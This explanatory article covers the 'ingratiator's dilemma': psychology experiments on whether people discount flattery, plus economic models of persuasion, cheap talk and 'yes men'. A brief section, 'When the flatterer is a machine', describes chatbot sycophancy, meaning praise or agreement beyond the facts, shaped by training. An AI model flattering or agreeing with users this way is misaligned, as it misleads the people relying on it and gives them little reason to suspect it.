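# The ingratiator's dilemma: do people discount flattery from humans and from AI?

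## What the ingratiator's dilemma is

The ingratiator's dilemma is that the more a person stands to gain from being liked, the more other people suspect that person's praise. Social psychologists have studied it since the 1960s. Suppose a manager will decide next week whether to give an employee a raise. He tells her that she ran the best meeting he has attended in years, and later says he shares her view of the new software. He may be sincere, but she has a reason to doubt him, and so does a colleague who overheard him.

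Psychologists use the term ingratiation for behaviour meant to make a particular person like you, usually to get something from them. If the employee is after the raise, both of his remarks are ingratiation. Monday's compliment is flattery, which is praise given to please someone or to gain something. In *Too Naïve to Lead*, a set of studies of leaders who reward their flatterers, Rogers, Sezer and Klein (2023) count praise as flattery "whether accurate or not", so flattery can be true. Tuesday's remark is opinion conformity, which is agreeing with someone in order to be liked by them. The manager is the target, and the colleague, who sees the flattery but is not its object, is a bystander.

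Whether an act is ingratiation depends on its motive. In the encyclopedia entry *Ingratiation*, the social psychologist Roos Vonk gives the example of helping a friend study for an exam. This is ingratiation if you want to borrow the friend's car afterwards and ordinary helpfulness if you don't, though it looks the same to an observer. Vonk adds that people often ingratiate themselves without being aware of it.

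### Jones's definition and the tactics

Research on the subject goes back largely to the social psychologist Edward E. Jones and his 1964 book *Ingratiation*. Tulips (1977), in *The Construction and Maintenance of Social Self-Presentation in Ingratiation Encounters*, quotes Jones's definition of ingratiation as episodes of social behaviour "designed to increase the attractiveness of the actor to the target". Jones recognised that this definition is too broad, since nearly everyone tries to be liked nearly all the time. He argued that ingratiators differ in going beyond what people normally expect of each other, and he used three theories of social life to explain how.

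The sociologist Erving Goffman held that people in conversation have an unspoken contract to protect each other's dignity. The ingratiator pretends to keep this contract while seeking a later benefit. George Homans described social life as an exchange in which people expect rewards in proportion to what they put in. The ingratiator cheats in this exchange by overstating his contribution. Tulips's examples are the student who tells his tutor that he wrote the essay under crushing pressure from other work, and the social climber who invents an aristocratic ancestor. John Thibaut and Harold Kelley modelled an encounter as a table of payoffs that depend on what both people do. A person with little power cannot change these payoffs, so he brings in something that does not belong in the table, as when an executive sets out to be amusing company for his manager.

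In all three versions, the ingratiator benefits from a rule that the target believes both of them are following, which is why detection does so much damage.

Jones sorted ingratiation into three main tactics: flattery, conformity with the target's opinions or values, and self-presentation, or describing or displaying oneself to seem attractive or worthy of reward. Another tactic is doing favours, which Jones and Camille Wortman discussed in their 1973 review of the research. The dilemma applies to all of these, but most clearly to praise and agreement, because both are supposed to express what the speaker thinks.

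### Why dependence spoils the praise

The employee depends on the manager because she controls something he wants, and this gives him a reason to want her to like him. Fisher (1982) reports in *Effects of the Reciprocity of Self-Disclosure Upon Attribution of Attractive Qualities* that Jones and Wortman considered such dependence necessary for ingratiation. But the manager knows that she decides on raises, so she can explain his compliment as an attempt to get one, without supposing that he believes it. A larger raise gives him a stronger motive to flatter her, but it also makes that explanation come to mind more easily. Fisher credits Jones with the conclusion that greater dependence makes an attempt at ingratiation more likely to backfire.

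Jones and Wortman explained this through attribution, the process by which people infer the causes of what others do. When an act has an obvious external reason, an observer learns little from it about the person's beliefs or character. A compliment from someone with nothing to gain is good evidence of admiration, but the same compliment a week before the raise could come from admiration or from wanting the raise, and the manager cannot tell which. Jean Anne Matter's 1978 dissertation on how children and adults judge ingratiators, *An attributional analysis of the effects of target status*, predicts from this account that people will think less well of ingratiators who have an ulterior motive and will expect them to be less likely to repeat their kindness in other situations or to other people.

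An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect could be. Suppose the manager thinks there is an even chance that the employee admires her work. She believes that when no raise is pending, six in ten admirers would compliment her, and one in ten of the others would do so out of politeness. A compliment should then lift her estimate from 50% to about 86%. With a raise pending, she expects compliments from nine in ten admirers and eight in ten of the others. The same compliment should then lift her estimate only to about 53%. If he says nothing, her estimate should fall to about 33%, so he cannot solve the problem by keeping quiet, even if he is sincere. This assumes that the manager correctly guesses how many people would flatter her insincerely. Laboratory experiments that began in the 1960s tested whether real targets correct for insincere flattery in this way.

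Fisher lists five conclusions, including suspicion, that Jones and Wortman thought a target of flattery might reach, each with a different effect on how much the target likes the speaker.

| What the target concludes | Effect on liking for the speaker |
|---|---|
| He is trying to manipulate me | Falls below where it was before the attempt |
| He says nice things to everybody | Little change |
| Anyone would say that in this situation | Little change |
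| He doesn't mean it, but he is being kind | May rise slightly |
| He means it | Rises |

The flatterer is aiming for the outcome in the last row. In two of the rows, the praise has no effect, which is easy to forget when people talk about flattery as if it either works or backfires. A manager who hears "great meeting" after every meeting can ignore the praise without suspecting an ulterior motive.

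### The decision to flatter

Jones also asked what makes a person ingratiate. According to Tulips, he proposed three factors: incentive, subjective probability of success and perceived legitimacy. Incentive includes how much the person wants the benefit, whether only this target can supply it, and how much harm the target could do in return. Tulips gives the example of a suitor deciding whether to compliment a woman and ask her out. His incentive depends on how much he wants to go out with her, whether she is the only one for him, and how badly a refusal would hurt. His probability of success depends on whether she will enjoy the compliment or is tired of hearing such things, and whether enjoying it would lead her to say yes. Fisher lists five factors from Jones and Wortman's later review, mostly because the review splits incentive into the kind of reward, its size relative to the risks,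 and the uniqueness of the target.

Legitimacy is the flatterer's sense of whether the flattery is justified. Most people regard ingratiation as slightly shabby, but a captured explorer who flatters the chief to save his life probably won't feel guilty about being insincere. Tulips objects that Jones did not need legitimacy as a separate factor, because moral discomfort can be subtracted from the value of the benefit like any other drawback.

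If Tulips is right, the whole decision fits in one line. Let *y* be the value of the benefit and *z* the harm from a failed attempt (the letters are Jones's), let *q* be the chance of success, and let *c* be the discomfort, which the flatterer pays either way. Flattery is worth trying when

*qy* − (1 − *q*)*z* − *c* > 0, or equivalently when *q* > (*z* + *c*) / (*y* + *z*).

With a raise worth 100, a harm of 20 and a discomfort of 10, the employee should flatter if he thinks his chance of success is above 25%. If the raise is worth 200, a chance of about 14% is enough. Dependence therefore raises *y*, which makes a lower chance of success acceptable, but it also lowers *q* because the manager is more suspicious. The formula doesn't determine which effect is larger. A flatterer with a great deal to gain may keep flattering even when he expects to be disbelieved most of the time.

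Tulips's simplification obscures Jones's view that much of the time people convince themselves they are not ingratiating at all. Someone who manages this removes the discomfort without changing anything else about the situation, and will probably sound more sincere.

### The version about high-status targets

Management researchers later gave the dilemma a somewhat different form. Inverse's *Sucking Up to Your Boss Has Big Workplace Consequences, Warn Scientists* credits Jones with defining the term in 1990. When Westphal and Shani (2016), in *Psyched-up to Suck-up*, took it up in a study of company directors, they described it as a fact about rank: the most attractive people to influence are those of high status, and they tend to be the hardest to ingratiate successfully. (Their subject was how some directors get round this by dwelling beforehand on what they have in common with the target.)

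Jones's version is about what a particular speaker stands to gain from a particular listener, while the rank version is about the listener's status. The two usually coincide because, according to Matter, people of very high status probably control things that others want, so an observer can assume an ulterior motive even when nobody has mentioned a benefit. Fradera (2016), in *How expert schmoozers trick themselves into liking their target*, a summary of the directors study for the British Psychological Society, offers a different reason, that people at the top have had plenty of practice in spotting flatterers.

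The explanations lead to different predictions. A junior clerk who controls one visa stamp has neither high rank nor much practice with flattery. On Jones's account, she should still doubt a compliment from an applicant because the motive is obvious. If resistance to flattery comes mainly from practice, she should be easy to fool. Practice would also protect a chief executive much better against clumsy flattery than against flattery that resembles sincere praise.

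### What suspicion can lower

When researchers say that people "discount" flattery, they can mean three things. Suspicion can make people believe the praise less, so that the manager no longer thinks her meeting was especially good. It can make them like the flatterer less. It can also reduce the flatterer's influence, meaning his chance of getting the raise.

These can occur in almost any combination. The listener doesn't believe the kindly white lie in Fisher's list, but may still like the speaker a little more for it. The manager might agree that her meeting was excellent, since flattery can be accurate, but resent the employee for choosing this week to mention it. Or she might recognize his motive, like him no better, and grant the raise anyway. Rogers and colleagues give several reasons leaders do this: refusing a request is uncomfortable, compliments make them feel indebted, and they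 don't want to seem cold. The researchers add that a bystander who sees the favour will probably conclude that the leader was fooled, whether or not she was.

*Poisoned Praise* (Kunstman, Fitzpatrick and Smith, 2018) shows that two of the losses can occur separately. The researchers told 121 undergraduates that they were working with a partner, in the role of boss, subordinate or equal. Those cast as boss believed they controlled the study's prizes. There was no partner, and a computer sent every participant the same kind of warm praise for a short piece they had written about their own personality. Participants then rated how far the praise was influenced by external factors, such as the partner wanting to be liked, and internal factors, such as their own creative ability. The researchers subtracted the internal score from the external one to get a discounting score.

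Bosses discounted the praise more than subordinates or equals did, and role accounted for about 13% of the variation in scores. Power had a much weaker and less certain effect on opinions of the partner. Bosses rated their partners as highly as the others did on good traits such as competence and somewhat higher on bad traits such as being fake, but the overall difference between the three groups on bad traits was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). The scores reflect how people explained the praise, which is an imperfect measure of whether they believed it, because a boss can think her partner wants to be liked and still think the praise is correct.

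A finding that people "see through" flattery therefore leaves open whether the flattery failed. For the employee, the raise is what counts.

### Where the doubt comes from

People doubt praise for two reasons. Suspicion from cues comes from the message, when the compliment is too lavish, arrives at a suspicious moment, or contradicts the opinion the speaker held last week. Suspicion of the source comes from what the listener knows about the speaker, such as what he stands to gain or how often he flatters people. A manager who notices that "best meeting in years" is too strong for a budget update is reacting to a cue. If she remembers that everyone is nice to her in the week before raises, she is suspicious of the source, and she doubts the honest employees as well.

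As Fisher summarises it, the advice Jones and Wortman drew from the research is almost entirely about cues. The ingratiator should compliment the target individually rather than in a group, keep compliments specific and discerning, and avoid favours that seem inappropriate. Fisher also cites evidence from Jones and colleagues that servile agreement is best avoided in some circumstances. A flatterer who follows this advice has what one can call skill, the ability to please while giving few cues that raise suspicion, but the manager still decides on his raise.

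More recent work on supervisors supports the idea that the strength of the cues matters. Wang, Liden, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Curvilinear Effect of Newcomer Ingratiation on Leader–Member Exchange*, argue that supervisors see more ingratiation from a new employee as more effort to build a relationship, but also start to look for selfish motives as it becomes blatant. In the first of their three field studies, the relationship between supervisor and newcomer was best at moderate levels of ingratiation.

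The supervisors themselves rated how much the newcomers ingratiated, and earlier studies had found that such ratings agree poorly with subordinates' reports of their own behaviour. The curve therefore describes the ingratiation that supervisors noticed, and it may leave out most of what the best flatterers did.

### When the flatterer is a machine

In AI research, sycophancy is a system's tendency to agree with, praise or validate its user beyond what the facts support. The term describes the system's behaviour and, unlike ingratiation as Jones defined it, does not require the system to want anything.

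A chatbot's motive for flattery is harder to see than an employee's. A manager knows that she controls the employee's raise, and she can notice when praise comes just before she decides on it. A chatbot's user has no raise to give, and the chatbot does not ask for one. Training pushed it towards pleasing answers before the conversation began, and the company that gains when users return is not visible in the exchange. A user who has never thought about this has little reason to suspect the chatbot and must rely on the cues.

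## The first experiments on suspected flattery, 1961–1978

The early experimenters usually told some participants that the speaker had something to gain and others that he had little or nothing to gain, then compared how the two groups judged him. They did not wait to see whether people would notice a flatterer's motive on their own. Much of this work came from Jones and his students and colleagues at Duke University.

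### Praise from someone who wants a favour

Hilda Dickoff, a doctoral student at Duke, ran the best-known of these experiments for her 1961 dissertation. Women students each took part in an interview and then heard either warm praise or a cooler evaluation, which Dickoff had arranged in advance. Some understood that the evaluator was only trying to be accurate, while others learned that she was a graduate student who hoped they would volunteer for her research. Each woman then rated how much she liked the evaluator.

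The women preferred an evaluator who praised them to one who did not, but they liked the one who praised them much less when she wanted volunteers. The dissertation remained unpublished, and most later accounts of it rely on Jones's 1964 book. The drop in liking doesn't show whether the women believed the praise or would have agreed to volunteer. The favour was also small, perhaps an hour in a laboratory, so the experiment is weak evidence about a flatterer who wants a promotion.

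Seventeen years later, David Drachman, Andre deCarufel and Chester Insko reported an experiment that seems to point the other way. Men in North Carolina heard comments about themselves from a person who needed a favour from them. Some heard only positive comments, some only negative ones, and some a mixture. The men most liked the person who gave only praise, although they understood that he stood to gain from being liked. They liked him just as much when the praise was untrue. Robert Cialdini retells the study in his popular book *Influence* as evidence of how defenceless people are against praise.

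The two results are compatible. Dickoff's drop came from comparing praise from a person with a motive with praise from a person without one, while the result Cialdini stresses came from comparing praise with criticism from someone who needs a favour. A person who needs a favour could be liked more for praising than for criticising, and still be liked less than if he had nothing to gain.

The finding about untrue praise is harder to reconcile with other work. In *Interpersonal attraction as a function of the accuracy of personal evaluations* (1969), each participant received evaluations from four confederates, people secretly working with the experimenter. The evaluations were either favourable or unfavourable and either accurate or inaccurate, with one confederate giving each combination. Participants liked the confederates more when the evaluations were favourable, and also when they were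 accurate. Hearing all four in a row may have made the inaccurate ones stand out, whereas someone who hears a single set of compliments, as most people do when they are flattered, has nothing to compare them with.

Inaccurate praise can also fail when nobody suspects a motive. Fisher cites a 1958 study by Howard and Berkowitz for the idea that people may not like someone back if he admires them for qualities they lack, and may doubt his intelligence as well as his motives. He cites Deutsch and Solomon (1959) for a similar exception among people with very low self-esteem, who distrust anyone who likes them. If the employee praises his manager's sense of humour and she knows she has none, she may simply conclude that he is a poor judge of people.

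### Agreement from someone who depends on you

In 1963, Jones, Jones and Gergen turned from praise to opinion conformity. Their participants followed an exchange of opinions between two people, one of whom either agreed very closely with the other or showed more independence. He also had either a strong or a weak reason to want the other person to like him. Participants thought less of him when he both depended on the other person and agreed with nearly everything.

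This design matters because it varied both the conformist's dependence, which gave participants a reason to suspect him, and how closely he agreed, which gave them a cue in his behaviour. Neither alone has to mean he is insincere, since a dependent person may really agree, and two people with nothing to gain from each other often think alike. The participants were bystanders, however, and they discounted the conformist's character. The study did not show that the person he agreed with would have doubted his sincerity, or that he would have failed to get what he wanted.

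Researchers also studied how flatterers behave. In the simplest experiments, they told some participants to make a good impression and others to describe themselves accurately. When Jones, Gergen and Davis did this in 1962 with women interviewed by a male graduate student, the women trying to impress him described themselves more favourably. According to Fisher, people told to ingratiate themselves also talk longer, reveal more about themselves and match the other person's opinions.

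Differences in rank made the tactics subtler. When Jones, Gergen and Jones gave similar instructions in a naval training programme in 1963, the lower-ranking men described themselves less favourably than a control group did, on at least some points. Boasting to a superior invites suspicion and perhaps a test, so modesty was probably the safer way to be liked. The men seem to have anticipated the dilemma before any target could react.

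In 1965 Jones, Gergen, Gumpert and Thibaut studied when people choose to ingratiate themselves. Male students worked on a simulated business task under a supervisor who would evaluate their performance. Some believed that he was free to decide which answers were good, and others that he had to follow answers fixed in advance. The experimenters also described him as caring either about getting along with people or about output. The students conformed most to his opinions when he was free to decide and valued good relations.

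Flattery has almost no chance of success when the answers are fixed, because a supervisor who likes you still can't change your score. It is also less likely to work on a supervisor who cares only about output. The students behaved much as Jones's account of incentives and chances predicts, conforming when being liked could improve their evaluation. The experiment measured the students' own conduct, which is rarer in this literature than ratings, but it does not show whether a real supervisor would have rewarded them.

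### Targets and bystanders

Much of the evidence came from observers, who might have judged flatterers more harshly than the people being flattered did. Jones had given two reasons to expect this, which Fisher summarises. Observers have no stake in believing praise of someone else. The people being flattered are also busy returning compliments and thinking of what to say next, so they have less attention to spare for the flatterer's behaviour.

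*Evaluation of an ingratiator by target persons and bystanders* (Jones, Stires and colleagues, 1968) was the first major attempt to compare how targets and bystanders judge an ingratiator. The claim that bystanders are harsher was still not settled in 1982, when Fisher called the evidence for it "suggestive" and cited work from 1963.

Part of the difficulty is that a difference in liking need not be a difference in suspicion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that targets give a praiser 8 out of 10 when he has no motive and 6 when he has one, while bystanders give him 6 and 4. The bystanders like him less in both cases, but the motive costs him two points with each group. Their lower ratings could simply reflect the fact that nobody paid them a compliment. To show that bystanders discount more, an experiment has to find that the motive itself costs the flatterer more with them, for example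 by taking him from 6 to 2. This test needs praise with and without a motive in front of both kinds of audience, and it was many years before the evidence was good enough to explain the gap. (When Gordon, in *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations*, later pooled the research, both the audience's role and the transparency of the ingratiation altered the results.)

Bystanders also form an opinion of the target. Fisher's own experiment, which falls just after this period, tested whether they would think better of someone who kept his distance from an ingratiator. Each of 80 undergraduates heard one of eight versions of a taped conversation between two people. The versions differed in whether one speaker was trying to ingratiate himself and whether the speakers confided in each other or held back. Fisher expected a target who returned an ingratiator's confidences to look gullible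 and dependent.

Fisher instead found that the listeners thought best of a target who answered confidences with confidences and worst of one who opened up to a person who was holding back. He tentatively concluded that the presence of an ingratiator does not automatically suspend the ordinary rule that people should return confidences. This helps the flatterer, because a target who wants to look gracious in front of others has a reason to play along even when she has doubts. But the experiment divided 80 listeners among eight versions, or about ten per version, so it could easily have missed a modest effect of suspicion.

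### How children judge the motive

If people discount praise by asking why the speaker gave it, the skill should take time to develop. Matter's 1978 dissertation, *An attributional analysis of the effects of target status*, tested this with boys and girls in the first, third and fifth grades (roughly six to eleven years old) and a control group of adults. Each participant heard four stories about a child who either did someone a favour or agreed with that person's opinions. This person was an unpopular classmate, a popular classmate or the child's teacher. In some stories the child had just learned that the person controlled something he badly wanted, and in others no such motive appeared. Participants rated the child, estimated how likely he was to do the same again, and judged how well his approach would work.

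Approval of ingratiation declined steadily with age. First graders mostly thought it was nice, would work, and was something the child would do again. They could explain why someone might do a favour to get something, but had trouble explaining why someone would agree with another person for the same reason. Among the older groups, the motive increasingly influenced how they judged the child and whether they expected him to repeat the act. Overall, participants liked favours far better than agreement. A favour is useful to the target whatever the motive, while insincere agreement is worth little.

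In one result that goes against the simple account, participants rated a child who agreed with the teacher's opinions more favourably when he had an ulterior motive than when he had none. Matter takes this to mean that sucking up to a teacher seems less deplorable if the temptation was strong. A motive can therefore excuse flattery as well as raise suspicion. A child who flatters the teacher with nothing to gain looks like a flatterer by nature, whereas one who wants a prize looks ordinary. The listener may find the second child's agreement less believable and still think better of him.

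The third graders also thought that a teacher would be fairly likely to pick the child who agreed with her, whereas the other groups expected favours to work much better on an adult. Matter suggests that third graders still judge by adult rules and fifth graders more by the standards of their peers. When asked how they would get something from one of the people in the stories, adults were more likely to suggest simply asking for it.

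### How much did the motive cost the flatterer?

The usual summary of this work is that people discount flattery when they suspect a motive. That could mean that the motive removes some of the benefit of praise, removes all of it, or leaves the speaker worse off than if he had kept quiet. The three can be put on one scale. Let *B* be how much people like someone who has not praised them, *U* how much they like someone whose praise they do not suspect, and *S* how much they like someone whose praise they do suspect. The share of the benefit that suspicion removes is

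(*U* − *S*) / (*U* − *B*).

With hypothetical ratings of 5 for *B* and 8 for *U*, a suspected flatterer who scores 6.5 has lost half the benefit, one who scores 5 has lost all of it, and one who scores 4 has lost more than the full benefit.

Dickoff's experiment shows that the discounted share was well above zero for her evaluator. The experiment by Drachman and his colleagues is often read as showing that the share was far below one, a reading that depends on the choice of the baseline *B*. The flatterer scored higher than people who criticised, but might not have scored higher than someone who made no comment. If a critic scored 3, a silent person 5 and a suspected flatterer 4.5, the flatterer would have done better to say nothing. The flatterer also scored higher than people who made mixed comments, which is a fairer comparison, so some benefit probably survived. The best comparison would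 be with a person who says nothing when everyone knows he needs a favour, since his silence might earn him credit for honesty or look unfriendly.

Fisher cites a 1970 study by Lowe and Goldstein as evidence that ingratiation backfires when a target or an observer detects an intent to manipulate. This need not conflict with the milder results, because people can know that someone has a motive for praising them without detecting an intent to manipulate. Dickoff's participants knew that the evaluator wanted volunteers, but some may have decided that she meant what she said.

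An average rating can hide differences between individuals. Suppose that half of a group accept the praise and rate the speaker 8, a quarter ignore it and rate him 5, and a quarter feel manipulated and rate him 2. The average is 5.75, as if the flatterer had kept a quarter of his 3-point benefit, though no individual reacted that way. For a flatterer with a single target, such as an employee flattering his manager, the average matters less than the chance that the target will feel manipulated.

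The evidence suggests that suspicion usually reduces, but does not eliminate, the liking that flattery earns, and that flattery can backfire when the target concludes that the speaker is manipulating her. The evidence is much weaker on whether targets stop believing the praise. The participants were mostly students, often in small groups, judging a stranger they would probably never deal with again. A manager hears from the same employee for years, so they both have time to learn, she about his habits and he about what she likes.

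The experimenters also usually raised suspicion themselves by pointing out what the speaker wanted. Their results therefore show how people respond to a motive they know about, but provide little evidence of how often people would notice it on their own. Outside the laboratory, a flatterer can hide his motive by choosing when to flatter.

The biggest gap is in evidence about influence, because the studies of audiences relied mainly on ratings of the speaker. Dickoff's setup came close to testing influence, since the evaluator wanted something that participants could give her, but its best-known result is how much they liked her.

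## Economic models of when suspicion limits flattery, 1982–2011

The early experiments measured how an audience reacts to a single instance of flattery. Economists have asked what happens when both sides keep adjusting. The employee flatters more if flattery works, but the more he flatters, the more the manager doubts him, which makes flattery less worthwhile. The two may reach an equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing what they do while the other stays the same. If they do, the amount of flattery at that point is a limit, because beyond it the manager is suspicious enough that more flattery gains the employee nothing.

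This works even if the manager never identifies a single false compliment, as long as she has a fair idea of how often the employee praises bad work. The limit therefore comes from suspicion of the source and doesn't depend on cues.

### A small model

The following model uses invented numbers for illustration. Each of a manager's meetings is good with probability *p*. Her employee can tell which ones were good, but she can't. He always praises a good meeting, and he praises a bad one with probability *f*. For simplicity, only praise of a bad meeting counts as flattery, although real flattery can be true.

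By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, her belief that a meeting was good once he has praised it is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

This is also the chance that his praise is honest. She wants to reward honest praise, so she grants him a favour only if this belief reaches some threshold *t*. Setting the belief equal to *t* and solving for *f* gives the highest rate of flattery at which praise still works:

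*f* = *p*(1 − *t*) / ((1 − *p*)*t*).

If 30% of her meetings are good and she rewards praise only when she is at least 50% sure it is honest, he can flatter her after at most 43% of the bad ones. Out of 100 meetings, he praises the 30 good ones and 30 of the 70 bad ones, so half of the praise she hears is honest. If he flattered her after one more bad meeting, the honest share would drop below half and she would stop rewarding praise.

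The cap depends on how good she thinks her own work is. If she thinks only 20% of her meetings are good, the cap falls to 25%. If she thinks half are good, there is no cap, because even if he praised every meeting, she would be 50% sure that a praised one was good.

Suppose she no longer knows how often he flatters her and recognises only half of his flattery, so her estimate of the rate is half the true figure. He can then flatter her after 86% of bad meetings before her estimate reaches 43%. If she recognises less than 43% of the flattery, her estimate never gets that high, so there is no cap. Strictly speaking, these are not equilibria, because she would behave differently if she knew the true rate.

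The cap also depends on the manager's threshold. There is evidence that targets enjoy praise, and a manager who does may be willing to reward it when she is only 40% sure. That raises the cap to 64%, and a threshold of 30% removes it.

| The manager | Highest rate of flattery that still works | Share of praise that is honest at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the rate and needs to be 50% sure | 43% | 50% |
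| Recognises half of the flattery | 86% | 33% |
| Recognises less than 43% of it | No limit | 30% |
| Knows the rate but is satisfied with 40% | 64% | 40% |
| Knows the rate but is satisfied with 30% | No limit | 30% |

### What the flatterer pays and gains

The cap marks the point where flattery stops working. To predict how much the employee will flatter, the model also needs what he stands to gain and lose. Let *c* measure the effort, discomfort or risk of each act of flattery, and let *g* be the value of the favour, which is *y* in Jones's formula.

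If he flattered less than 43% of the time, she would always grant the favour, so he would do better to flatter after every bad meeting. If he flattered more than 43% of the time, she would never grant it, so he would do better to save himself the cost. Neither has a reason to change only when he flatters exactly 43% of the time, which leaves her indifferent between granting and refusing. He must also be indifferent between flattering and keeping quiet, so she must grant the favour after praise with probability *c*/*g*. With a cost of 10 and a favour worth 100, she grants it after one compliment in ten. The same result could also describe many managers, a tenth of whom respond to praise.

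The rate of flattery in this equilibrium doesn't depend on *c* or *g*, provided that the cost is smaller than the gain. If the employee becomes more skilled and his cost falls from 10 to 5, he still flatters after 43% of bad meetings, and half of all praise is still honest. The manager believes the praise as much as before, but she now grants the favour after only one compliment in twenty, half as often as before. Because she cannot tell honest praise from flattery, a sincere employee's chance of getting the favour after a good meeting also halves.

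A bigger favour, like a lower cost, reduces the chance that flattery succeeds, which is the ingratiator's dilemma expressed numerically. Adding the harm *z* that a failed attempt does to the flatterer changes the probability to (*z* + *c*) / (*g* + *z*). With the earlier figures for the employee's raise, this is 25%, or about 14% for the larger raise. These are the lowest chances at which flattery is worth trying, and suspicion lowers the employee's prospects to that level in equilibrium.

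If flattery takes no effort and failure does no harm, the flatterer will praise every meeting as long as there is any chance of a favour. In equilibrium there is no such chance, so he may as well praise everything. Praise then carries no information, and the manager's belief stays at 30% whatever the flatterer says.

### When the audience knows the strategy

The 43% figure has a counterpart in *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), which describes a prosecutor who wants every defendant convicted and a judge who wants to convict only the guilty. Both believe that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate and must by law report the full result. An investigation that always revealed the truth would lead to convictions in 30% of cases. His best choice is an investigation that points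 to guilt for all guilty defendants and for three in seven (43%) of the innocent. The judge then convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to win convictions.

A rational judge's beliefs must average out to the 30% she started with. If she convicts only when she is at least 50% sure, the prosecutor can win convictions in at most 60% of cases, since 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove more generally that a speaker gains at least as much in their set-up as in any other form of communication between the same two people. So however skilled the employee is, a rational manager who understands what he is doing would grant him the favour after at most 60 meetings in 100.

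The judge gains nothing from the prosecutor's investigation. Without it, she would acquit everyone and be right 70% of the time. With it, she correctly acquits 40 defendants in 100 and correctly convicts 30, so she is still right 70% of the time.

The prosecutor does much better than the employee because he cannot tamper with the result and the judge can see which investigation he chose. The employee decides whether to flatter after he has seen how the meeting went, and the manager knows it. With a cost of 10 and a favour worth 100, he wins the favour after about 6 meetings in 100. If he could bind himself to complete honesty, he would win it after 30. If he could bind himself to flattering after exactly 43% of bad meetings, he would win it after 60. Because he is free to flatter, he loses most of the favours that sincere praise would have won. Kamenica and Gentzkow give examples of people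 who can bind themselves, such as a school that fixes its grading policy in advance or a drug company that must register a trial before it begins. An individual paying compliments usually has no way to do this.

Their analysis also shows that the speaker's gain depends on how his reward changes with the audience's belief. The prosecutor gains because his reward jumps from nothing to a conviction when the judge's belief reaches 50%. If the manager instead paid a bonus in exact proportion to her belief that the meeting was good, flattery at a known rate would earn the employee nothing on average, because each compliment would be worth less. If the bonus rose faster and faster as she became surer, he would do best to commit to complete honesty.

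### Free words and exaggerated ones

In the small model, free flattery destroys the information in praise because the employee wants the same favour however bad the meeting was. A lecture published by MIT OpenCourseWare uses a similar case, an applicant who tells an employer that she is a good worker, as a contrast to situations in which free talk can be credible. The theory of those situations began with Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*. Their speaker knows something the listener doesn't, every message costs him the same, and the two of them want somewhat different things. Economists call this cheap talk. Crawford and Sobel proved that in equilibrium he reports, in effect, only which of several ranges the truth lies in. (Kono and Kandori (2021) later found incorrect statements in one of the proofs but confirmed the theorem.)

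In an example with invented numbers, the quality of the manager's plan is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10. The employee would like her to think it one point better than it is, because he enjoys working on it but would also suffer if she put everything into a bad plan. His words can then convey at most two grades. He calls the plan "weak" if its quality is below 3 and "good" if it is above 3, and she takes these words to mean about 1.5 and about 6.5. If the quality is exactly 3, he would like her to think 4, which is equally far from both, so he has no reason to shift the dividing line. If he wanted her to overrate the plan by 2.5 points or more, she would learn nothing from his words.

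On average the manager forms the right opinion of the plan, and the employee's bias only makes his praise vaguer. Crawford and Sobel also showed that talk can be more informative when the two people's interests are closer. A slightly biased colleague is therefore still worth listening to. The small model leaves this out because its employee cares only about the favour.

Cheap-talk models don't explain why praise so often sounds inflated. Words in these models mean whatever the audience has learned to take them to mean, so "weak" could serve as well as "superb". Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, added some credulous listeners, who take words literally. In their simplest example, a speaker who wants the average listener to overrate something by *b* exaggerates by *b*/*α*, where *α* is the share of credulous listeners.

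A tutor writing a reference might want employers to overrate the student by one point on average. If one employer in five believes references literally, the tutor exaggerates by five points. The other employers know this and subtract five, so they judge the student correctly. The credulous fifth overrate the student by five points, which makes the average error one point. If only one employer in twenty were credulous, the tutor would exaggerate by twenty points and get the same average. As credulous listeners become rarer, the speaker exaggerates more and misleads the remaining ones by more, but still produces the average error he wants.

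This works only because the scale has no top. If there were a highest possible rating, the speaker would eventually run out of stronger words, and the careful listeners could no longer tell the best cases apart. The result also concerns a speaker who addresses many people and cares about their average response.

Kartik and colleagues also consider a single listener who may or may not be credulous. The speaker exaggerates in this case too, as long as he thinks she might be credulous. A manager could therefore hear extravagant praise every week without believing any of it, so the amount of flattery in a workplace is a poor guide to whether it succeeds.

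The same paper includes a speaker who dislikes lying. His exaggeration rises towards *b*/*k*, where *k* measures how strongly he dislikes a lie of a given size. Halving *k* doubles this limit, but a careful listener still works out the truth. This speaker falls between the two cases that most theorists had studied, which Kartik (2009), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, describes as talk in which lying carries no penalty and talk in which people may withhold facts but cannot lie.

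Credulous listeners can also remove a speaker's reason to fix its own bias. If every investor corrects for a bank's bias, nobody fully trusts its analysts' advice, so the bank loses by having biased analysts and should want to separate its research from its investment banking. But if some investors are credulous, the bank can profit from misleading them. Kartik and colleagues therefore see a possible case for making the separation compulsory, which would protect credulous investors and leave careful ones no worse off.

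### Rewards that produce agreement, and suspicion that silences honesty

The manager in these models responds to praise but doesn't control how much she receives. A real manager also designs the rewards, which can create the problem. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) showed how this happens when a firm pays people according to a supervisor's judgement of their work.

*Why Yes Men*, a post on the economics blog Overcoming Bias, describes the basic mechanism. A boss wants an employee to work hard at estimating something whose true value nobody will ever learn. She has a rougher estimate of her own, so she can only reward him for how close his estimate comes to hers. Suppose his tests indicate that new software will save 100 hours a month, but he has heard her guess 40. If his bonus depends on agreeing with her, he will report a figure closer to 40. She loses the same information as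 she would through what psychologists call opinion conformity, though his behavior doesn't quite fit that term because he doesn't need her to like him.

In Prendergast's model, workers' desire to conform comes from the firm's need to make them work. The firm may therefore do best to give up incentive pay and accept less effort in return for honest reports, or to let the people at the top make more of the decisions. So the firm partly chooses how much to limit agreement.

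Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, disputed that the firm must choose between hard work and truthful reporting. They showed that a suitably designed contract, which they called an integrity contract, can produce both. Ordinary workplaces probably could not write contracts as precise as the theory requires, since managers reward people in many informal ways. Nyman and Cummins, in *Yes Men in Tournaments*, found that employees can also become yes men when they compete with each other for a prize.

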